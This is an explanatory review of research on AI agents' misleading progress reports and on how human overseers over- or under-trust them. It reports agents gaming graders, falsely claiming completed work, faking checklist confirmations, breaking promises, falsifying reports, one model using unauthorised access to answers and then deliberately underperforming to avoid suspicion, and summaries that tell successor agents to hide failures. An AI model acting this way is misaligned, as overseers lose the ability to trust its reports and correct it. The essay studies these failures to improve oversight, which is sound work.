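In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes models more convincing to people without making them more correct. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards that imitated human ratings. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

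The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output after the models were trained, although the output was barely more accurate. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. They also accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers to questions, up from 46.7%, when the model was trained with the more general of the two rewards. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

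These results are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports major bugs in the study's code that, in the reviewers' view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a longer account of their review, they say their evidence is not comprehensive, so they haven't ruled out the effect. The original study still matters as an early attempt to measure the problem with real evaluators, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of what normal training does.

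### Whether models follow what the grader wants

As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model's behavior during training doesn't show whether it is doing what they intend or whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by changing what the models had learned about the grader.

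Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then took the same test, in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a programming task.

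Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, neither of which had received safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

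The late snapshot was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. In one run, it recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even when the task succeeds. It then reasoned that if it kept its word, the tests would fail and the grader would mark it down. It made the promise, used the tool anyway, and didn't tell the user.

In a second test, closer to a progress report, the model would suffer some negative consequence unless it falsified figures in regulatory reports. The early snapshot again behaved similarly under both sets of documents, but the late one falsified reports much more often when it had learned that the grader rewards completion.

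The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four snapshots and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

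The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents. Documents about a grader that rewards completion barely changed the rate, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut it sharply. This is consistent with the model already acting as if completion is what gets rewarded. However, the researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the two sets of documents explains the result, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what the grader rewards, but not how much of that dependence remains in the agents people use.

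### Three explanations for misleading reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, connects the training problem to everyday reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He describes a tendency he calls **apparent-success-seeking**, in which the agent tries to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims such as doing the job or being honest about it. He bases this mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on hard tasks that ran for a long time unsupervised.

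In one case, a user asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they also used the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and saw errors showing it had failed, but reported that the task was done.

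Greenblatt found that agents tended to skip the harder parts of a job, especially when it was hard to see whether those parts had been done. Their reports often contained long lists of finished steps. When he required an agent to confirm in writing that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, it sometimes wrote the confirmation without completing the checklist. He suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, and he attributes most of the behavior to a mixture of habits that scored well there. He doesn't think the agents are carrying out a deliberate plan, and says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

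The second explanation is a mislearned goal, which an agent can acquire without ever fooling a grader. Suppose that an agent nearly always finished its tasks in training and then said so. Training couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to report finished work from one that had learned to end every task with a success message. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case from a video game, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. An agent that has learned to end with a success message will make false reports only on tasks it doesn't finish.

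The third explanation is plain error, which can also lean toward good news. On a long job, an agent may produce more text than the model can take in at once, and the software then replaces older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out details, the agent may fill the gap from its original plan. The plan lists intended steps, so an agent that mistakes it for a record of completed work will report too much success, even with no motive to do so. An agent may also repeat a subagent's mistake without detecting it.

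The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When someone asks whether the work is complete | When the agent has reason to expect a check | Where misleading reports should be most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apparent-success-seeking** | The agent can usually name the gap | Reports become more accurate | Work that is hard to check |
| **Mislearned goal** | The agent can usually name the gap | Reports change little | Tasks the agent can't finish, unlike most of those in training |
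| **Plain error** | The agent often repeats the mistake unless it looks again | Reports improve only if the agent rechecks its work | Very long runs, after details have dropped out |

### What evidence separates them

Agents' answers to direct questions are the most useful evidence that their misleading reports aren't plain errors. When Greenblatt asked agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't. He also had an agent merge several approaches to a problem, one of which got its good results by blatant cheating. The agent described the approaches without flagging the cheating, but identified it immediately when he asked. It couldn't have done so that readily if it had lost the information.

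The question may itself suggest the answer, which weakens the observation. An agent might take "did you complete the full instructions?" as a sign that the user has found something missing. Greenblatt notes that agents sometimes treat a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one, and that an agent once kept asking him where the problem was when there was none. A fairer test would ask the same question of agents that had finished their work and count how many wrongly said they hadn't. Agents can also look back at their files before they answer, so the answer may reflect a new check rather than the information they had when they wrote the report.

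Other evidence suggests that lost information doesn't fully explain the false reports. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues chose sets of files that fit within the models' limits, and agents still claimed to have read files they had never opened. In one of the logic tasks used by Bottman and Oblomkov, the model gave wrong answers after training had taught it to bluff, but the researchers could still read the correct ones from its internal activity.

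Apparent-success-seeking and a mislearned goal are harder to tell apart, because an agent with either would be expected to admit the gap when asked. The best evidence for distinguishing them comes from Højmark and colleagues. A fixed habit of claiming success should have produced similar behavior whatever the model had learned about the grader, but the late snapshot's rate of broken promises fell from 87% to 9%. They also quote Anthropic's account of a case that a habit of reporting success would not explain. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

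These cases involve broken promises, falsified figures and cheating, but most unfaithful reports are much more mundane. A routine "all changes are in place" could easily come from a habit that has nothing to do with whether the agent expects to be checked. The early o3 snapshot fits that explanation better, since it responded only weakly to what it had learned about the grader. The two explanations also overlap, because the mixture of habits Greenblatt describes could include a mislearned habit of announcing success.

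Plain error still explains some cases. Greenblatt says he often can't tell whether a failure comes from a bad tendency or from limited ability, for example when an agent relaxes the conditions of a hard problem without noticing that this makes the result worthless. He also saw Opus 4.5 stop early most often near the limit on how much text it could handle. Losing track of details would explain that, but so would a habit of finishing before the limit, learned in training where reaching it meant failure. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, agents hid fewer failures when the instructions no longer required an answer in a fixed format, which suggests that some of them had thought the format left no room to admit failure.

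The evidence suggests that agents' reports lean toward good news mainly because training rewards the appearance of success, and that mislearned habits and plain error add to the problem. This evidence is strongest for models that researchers trained or altered for an experiment. For commercial agents, it consists mostly of one experienced user's observations and of tests that record what agents do but not why.

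### Greenblatt's forecast

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior would be greatly reduced, or would at least no longer be among the main obstacles to getting useful work from agents. He estimated about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Overselling makes agents less useful to paying customers, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it.

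Greenblatt's forecast covers only tasks that are as hard for future agents as his were for the models he used, and about as hard to check. An agent that can now finish last year's tasks, and so reports on them honestly, wouldn't count. He is more confident that agents will stop quitting early without good reason than that they will stop overselling. He also expects the problem to persist in work where experts disagree and no program can verify the result.

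The forecast's year runs until April 2027, so it can't be settled yet. The best later evidence is a test that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. Claude Opus 5, a successor to the models Greenblatt used, was the least misleading model in the test, but it still falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of 100 runs and admitted a gap in only 25. So the behavior was still common on long file reviews about five months into the forecast.

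Whether it has been greatly reduced is harder to say. Smyth and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so their results can't show a trend from those models to newer ones. Their tasks also differ from Greenblatt's. He expected faster progress on problems that are easy to notice and measure, and a false claim to have opened a file is easy to check against the agent's tool calls. The persistence of such claims is therefore some evidence against the more optimistic part of his forecast.

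There are also signs of the commercial pressure he was counting on. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic now scores false completion claims in its documentation of the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. Developers who measure a problem have a better chance of reducing it, but they may make more progress on the cases they measure than on work that is hard to check.

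## How people come to trust reports too much or too little

Developers haven't eliminated false reports, so overseers still have to judge which ones to believe. They can err by believing a false report or doubting an accurate one. Researchers have studied both errors for decades, mostly in people who work with older kinds of automation, such as cockpit warning systems. Research on people who supervise AI agents is newer and much more limited, but it suggests that overseers often accept claims they could have checked.

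### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well a system performs. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, describe calibrated trust as free of both misuse and disuse, a distinction they take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain that people misuse automation when they rely on it in conditions it wasn't suited to, usually without realizing it, and disuse it when they reject help it could have given them.

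Calibrated trust in a progress report means relying on each claim roughly in proportion to how often claims of that kind have turned out to be right. A developer misuses a report by releasing a program because the agent wrote "all tests pass", when the tests never ran the real program. Repeating a file review that the agent did properly is disuse. Lee and See point out that reliance is usually a matter of degree. An overseer might accept an agent's list of changed files but run the tests again.

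Readers who trust everything an agent writes equally will trust some of it too much or too little. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record. In nine reports, the builders made claims that the record didn't support, and in all nine they claimed completion. In another 21, they admitted partial completion or failure, and none of those reports conflicted with the record. In one of the nine, the model Qwen3.6 wrote that its web-research agent was complete and that every citation resolved, although the judge had reported no matching citations one round earlier.

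An admission therefore deserves more trust than a claim of success, which fits with agents' errors tending to make their work look better than it is. But the sample is small. Even if 13% of such admissions were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no errors about one time in 20.

### Acting on a wrong message and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong message without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. An overseer makes a commission error by merging a broken fix that the agent said was finished, and an omission error by failing to notice that the agent left some files unread when its report doesn't mention them.

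Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong or miss events, but told them the gauges were always accurate.

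In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

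The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 that it didn't. Someone who looked only at the totals would see that the aid helped, but not that it also made its own failures harder to catch.

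The students made these errors by relying on the aid too much, even though they underrated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling an overseer how often agents' reports are wrong may therefore do little on its own to change how that overseer reads the next one.

Experienced pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely showed an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they wrote afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who explained their decisions also tended to "remember" expected cues that had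 never appeared. An overseer who is sure they checked something may therefore be mistaken.

These rates come from older automation and may not hold for agents' reports. The students had accurate gauges on the same screen, whereas an overseer has to open a transcript or run a program to find contrary evidence. An agent can also give reasons for a false claim, which the aid couldn't. Both differences could make errors more likely, but the students had only ten seconds to react to a gauge while steering, and an overseer can usually take longer.

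### Why people check a reliable source less

Checking an agent's reports takes effort, and if the reports are right 94% of the time, about 16 of every 17 checks find nothing wrong. Each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile, and an overseer who rarely sees errors gets little practice at recognizing them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The students in the flight task had to steer while they watched the gauges, and those with an aid relied on it for much of the monitoring.

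Many people want to leave an agent running while they do something else and then come back to review the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology firm trying out an agent that works in a web browser. Eight of them wanted to use it this way.

By the same reasoning, people should miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. The flight experiment can't confirm this, because the aid failed at the same rate for everyone. It shows only that people miss the occasional failures of a good aid.

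Skitka distinguishes people who miss an error because they never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it but give it less weight than the computer's message. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide such differences, and that training or new procedures won't fix every cause. A shorter transcript might help an overseer who doesn't currently open transcripts, but not one who reads them and believes the agent's summary anyway.

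The evidence is mixed on whether making people answerable for the result helps. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

### The shortcuts that developers use

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how professionals check agents' work. It draws on interviews in mid-2025 with 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers who used agents daily. Few watched an agent while it worked. The developers relied mainly on reviewing the result afterwards, and they used four shortcuts to make the review manageable.

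| Shortcut | What the developer assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading the plan** | The agent did what the plan describes | The agent skips a step or does something else |
| **Relying on passing tests** | The tests cover everything that matters | The tests use a stand-in for the real program |
| **Skimming summaries and output** | A serious problem will stand out | The summary doesn't mention the problem |
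| **Deferring on unfamiliar subjects** | The agent knows more than the developer | The developer can't recognize a wrong explanation |

One developer compared the agent's summary of its changes with the reasoning it had given along the way, to see whether it "did the right thing based on what it said". Both accounts came from the agent, so this check could expose an inconsistency but not a mistake that appeared in both. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but much weaker if they tend to make the same ones.

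Developers depended most on the agent where they knew least. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some developers were much stricter when the stakes were higher. One said he read and approved every line in serious projects, where colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. The interviews show which shortcuts people use, but not how often each one leads them to miss an error. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the study provides little evidence about how people check a job that runs for hours.

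*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, but had never used a coding agent. They worked on programming problems with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, and solved 60% correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, the agent took up 12.5 minutes of their time, and Copilot took up 25.1.

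But 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better. With Copilot, they always ran the code themselves. With the agent, they tended to ask it to run the code and explain what it had changed. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. A student who accepts the agent's answer is relying on another report from the same source. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the students could spot a false answer, but their results show why people accept relying on the agent, since it worked much better than Copilot on these problems.

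People can also be more confident in work that is worse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

### How the form of a report affects acceptance

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of how people check an agent's finished work. All three used Magentic-UI, which shows each step the agent takes, along with summaries and screenshots of the web pages it visits.

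In the first study, participants gave the agent everyday tasks. One participant asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The agent got the answer wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

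Length was part of the problem. Nine of the 12 participants found the step-by-step record too wordy or repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a detail after missing it the first time. A short summary avoids this but can hide the step that went wrong. In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge finished answers. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

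When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps shows that the agent had a good plan, but any of those steps could still have failed. The flowchart may have encouraged this mistake by drawing attention to the sequence.

The third study tested an improved checklist against the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The checklist marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

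The published averages imply these counts:

| Participant's judgement | Ordinary display | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted a correct answer** | 22 times, confidence 5.05 | 24 times, confidence 4.71 |
| **Accepted a wrong answer** | 11 times, confidence 3.64 | 11 times, confidence 4.82 |
| **Rejected a wrong answer** | 13 times, confidence 3.54 | 13 times, confidence 4.23 |
| **Rejected a correct answer** | Twice, confidence 1.50 | Never |

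Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The checklist helped them reject the other 13 faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But it also made their confidence less useful, because they were about as sure when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. With the ordinary display, they were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted.

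The study was too small to establish the size of this effect, and the uncertainty range for the confidence result extends almost to zero. Participants also knew to look for errors, and half the answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be right and have other work waiting are unlikely to do better.

There is less direct evidence on confident wording in agents' reports. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that his agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time but always sounded very confident, so he couldn't tell when it was wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research by Kim and colleagues, which found that people were less likely to rely uncritically on AI answers that expressed uncertainty in words. A participant in the second Magentic-UI study preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find. She felt the other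 formats made the result seem more certain than it was.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that search summaries were more persuasive to people who already trusted AI. The summaries were about public issues rather than an agent's own work, so the result may not apply to progress reports.

### Approval and interruption in everyday use

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve each action, such as a command or a change to a file, or let the agent approve actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users choose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

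This looks like a change in how people supervise rather than a simple loss of care. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something seems wrong, instead of approving every step. That can be a sensible use of attention, but it only catches problems that are visible while the agent is running, and a false statement in the final report may not look wrong. The trend may also overstate how much trust has grown. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken time to change a setting they never wanted.

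People who approve each of an agent's actions may still not review them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve those too, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic used the figure to argue for automatic approval, which it says did at least as well as manual review in its own tests.

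These figures are about permission to act, not whether people believe the final report. The two are connected because an overseer who approves fewer steps sees less of the work. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, so the reports that follow have more unseen work to cover.

Experience can improve an overseer's trust only if the overseer accurately remembers what went wrong. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. When the researchers then showed participants scenarios, 13 of the 16 who rated excessive flattery or apology said they had met it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across all 23 kinds of failure, how often people recalled a failure unprompted was almost unrelated to how often they recognized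 it. Participants also considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. An overseer's impression that an agent "usually gets it right" may therefore leave out many of the failures that matter.

### What too little trust costs

People who distrust an agent spend time checking its work, which can cancel the benefit of delegating. Mittal and colleagues quote a Reddit user who watched most of what the agent did because it strayed so often, and the work took several times longer than doing it alone. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agent saved successful students about 12.6 minutes per problem. A student who spent that long on extra checks would have saved no time, although the agent might still have helped them solve problems they couldn't solve with Copilot.

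An overseer may also reject good work. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants who used the ordinary display rejected two correct answers, with little confidence in either decision. The checklist seems to have prevented this error, but participants who used it caught no more wrong answers, so a report format can reduce disuse without reducing misuse.

The most wasteful kind of distrust is doubting the rest of a report because it admits gaps. An overseer who drops an agent for admitting gaps may replace it with one that doesn't report them.

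### After an exposed falsehood

Little direct evidence shows how people's behavior changes after they catch an agent in a false report. Mittal and colleagues found that the kind of failure affected how willing participants said they would be to keep delegating, but the participants were responding to written scenarios. They also cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating after an agent had exceeded its authority, even when they rated the result as successful. People may therefore lose trust in an agent for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its reports.

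A sharp drop in trust after one false report can be reasonable. Suppose an overseer thinks an agent has an 80% chance of being careful, with 2% of its reports false, and a 20% chance of being careless, with 40% false. The overseer should expect 9.6% of the agent's reports to be false. If the first report the overseer checks is false, the chance that the agent is careless rises to 83%, and the expected share of false reports rises to about 34%. If that report had been accurate, the expected share would have fallen only to about 7%. Because a careful agent would rarely make a false report, one false report is much stronger evidence than one accurate report.

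In this invented example, the expected share would fall back below 9.6% only after seven accurate reports in a row. The overseer would have to check all seven, since an unchecked report provides no evidence either way. Someone who stops using the agent after the first falsehood, or who keeps accepting its reports unchecked, will never find out whether that falsehood was an exception.

The drop in trust after a false report becomes disuse when the overseer starts to distrust claims that the error gives little reason to doubt. If an agent wrongly reported that a fix worked, the overseer has good reason to doubt its next report of success, but much less reason to doubt its list of changed files, which the overseer can check against the files in a few seconds.

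## What missing, late and optimistic information does to judgement

Even an overseer who knows which claims to doubt can judge only the information they receive. An agent may omit a problem from its report, or mention one that another agent leaves out of its summary. News of a failure can arrive hours late, and an agent can describe a failing job as nearly finished. People who run large projects had these difficulties long before AI agents existed, so some of the evidence comes from research on human staff.

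### What silence should tell a reader

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a sceptical reader can force a sender to reveal everything. Suppose an agent has to review 100 files and reads 20, 40, 60, 80 or all 100, each with equal probability. It can prove how many it read or leave the number out, but it can't lie, and it chooses whichever option makes the overseer's estimate higher.

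If the overseer takes a missing number to mean the average, 60, an agent that read 80 or 100 files gains by proving it. Only agents that read 20, 40 or 60 files then stay silent, and their average is 40. Once the overseer realizes this, an agent that read 60 files also gains by reporting its number, which lowers the average for silent agents to 30. An agent that read 40 then does the same. Only agents that read 20 files, the worst case, still stay silent, so the overseer can take a missing number to mean 20.

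An overseer who stops at the first step does much worse. Silent agents have read 40 files on average, but the overseer assumes they have read 60.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had left out, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. A column about the experiment on VoxEU, an economics research site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is withheld.

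Overseers rarely get that feedback. They learn what an agent left out only if the omission causes visible trouble later, and by then they may not connect the trouble to the report.

Progress reports also don't meet several of the argument's conditions. An agent can make false claims, whether or not it is lying, as agents did in more than half of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. If an overseer is sceptical only about silence, the agent that claims the most looks best, so the overseer also needs some way of checking claims. An agent may also have lost track of what it did, and then it can't disclose the gap however sceptical its reader is.

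The argument also assumes that the sender reacts to the reader. An agent's reporting habits come mostly from training, so one overseer's private doubts won't make it more forthcoming. Those doubts still protect the overseer from false conclusions, but only if the overseer knows which facts to expect, since someone who has never heard of a test won't notice that the report leaves it out.

When an omission could be harmless, an overseer can treat it as evidence without assuming the worst. Suppose an agent runs the full set of tests in 70 of 100 jobs. It mentions the tests in 80% of the jobs where it ran them, and never claims to have run them when it didn't. Then 56 reports mention the tests and 44 don't, and the agent ran the tests in only 14 of those 44 jobs. A report that doesn't mention the tests should therefore lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that they were run from 70% to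 32%. If the agent mentioned the tests only half the time it ran them, an omission would be weaker evidence, and the estimate would fall only to 54%.

### How caveats get lost between reports

Even when an agent properly discloses a gap, the person at the end of the reporting chain may never hear of it. Suppose a subagent reports that a fix works but adds that it tested the fix only against a stand-in for the real program. The main agent summarizes this for the overseer, the overseer tells a manager, and the manager tells a client. If each of the three passes on the caveat 80% of the time, the client hears it about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If five had to pass it on, the figure would be about 33%. For the caveat to get through three 90% of the time, each would have to pass it on about 97% of the time.

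The calculation assumes that each layer's choice is independent of the others, but a warning that one writer finds important will probably seem important to the next. Suppose every writer always keeps the half of the caveats that seem more important, such as warnings about lost data, and keeps each of the others with probability 0.6. The first layer still keeps 80% of the caveats, but later layers keep a larger share of what reaches them because more of it is important, so 61% survive three layers instead of 51%. All the losses are among the caveats that seem less important, and only 22% of those survive. A note that somebody tested a fix on a stand-in is probably one of them.

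In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured such losses in chains of AI agents. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a library renovation plan and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 tracked details remained, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived. Hedges, such as the warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step, but the facts they qualified often survived.

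If half of the hedges disappeared at every step, only one in eight would survive three layers, compared with about half at a retention rate of 0.8. That estimate is uncertain because the article contained only two tracked hedges and the instruction to "share the important parts" encouraged the agents to shorten the text. Asking them to preserve every caveat might have produced a different result, but the instruction they received is close to what people ask for when they want a summary.

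Relaying a text repeatedly can make tentative claims sound more assertive and confident ones less so. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they had almost completely converged, near 4.4. If agents' reports changed in the same way, an overseer could no longer use tone to tell a careful admission from a reckless overclaim. People who read texts from the end of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well.

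Other research on AI systems describes the same loss. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) looks at a system in which one agent interviews a person, another extracts the information and a third answers questions about it. It reports that the stored information didn't adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the third agent presented them all with equal confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a checker at the end of a chain then receives a polished answer without the doubts that should have prompted a closer look.

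### Summaries of summaries

Agents on long jobs also pass information to themselves through compaction, in which a summary replaces older messages. Each new summary builds on the previous one.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how handing work from one agent to another affects what they learn. Six models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was long enough to state all the rules. Every model learned less when the work was handed over. For most models, the eight agents had learned about as much by the end as the single agent had after four rounds.

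Agents usually kept the correct facts from the previous note but rarely added missing ones. With the two strongest models, a correct fact reappeared in the next note 89% and 87% of the time, while a missing fact was added only 14% or 15% of the time. At those rates, gains and losses balance when the notes contain a little over half the facts, close to the 50% at which the notes levelled off. When a note stated a fact wrongly, the next agent corrected it only 16% or 20% of the time.

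Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When Liu let the writers see the full record of earlier rounds but kept the 300-character limit, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the games where it had been largest. Passing the whole record to a fresh agent removed almost all of the loss, so changing agents does little harm by itself. Telling writers to mark what they had verified, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, barely helped.

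Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work, and his games measured lost understanding, not dishonest reporting. But they show why, if one summary leaves out a gap, later summaries are likely to leave it out too, even when no agent has a motive to hide it.

Summaries can also introduce misleading content. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of summaries that two models wrote during training. In some, the models told the agent continuing the work to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later training. An overseer who reads only the final report could not tell that such an instruction had shaped it.

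### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment on delegation with the OverclaimBench tasks. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, in 1,200 runs. In half the runs, the agent had to use subagents for substantial parts of the review and combine their findings, and in the other half it had to do the whole review itself.

Delegation improved the reviews. On average, agents and their subagents together opened 97.3% of the files and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 86.9% and 49.9% for agents working alone. But they seldom disclosed that a review was incomplete. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

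| Result | Without subagents (600 runs) | With subagents (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Opened every file** | 258 | 405 |
| **Incomplete, and admitted it** | 66 | 12 |
| **Incomplete, and didn't mention the gap** | 69 | 85 |
| **Incomplete, but claimed full coverage** | 207 | 98 |

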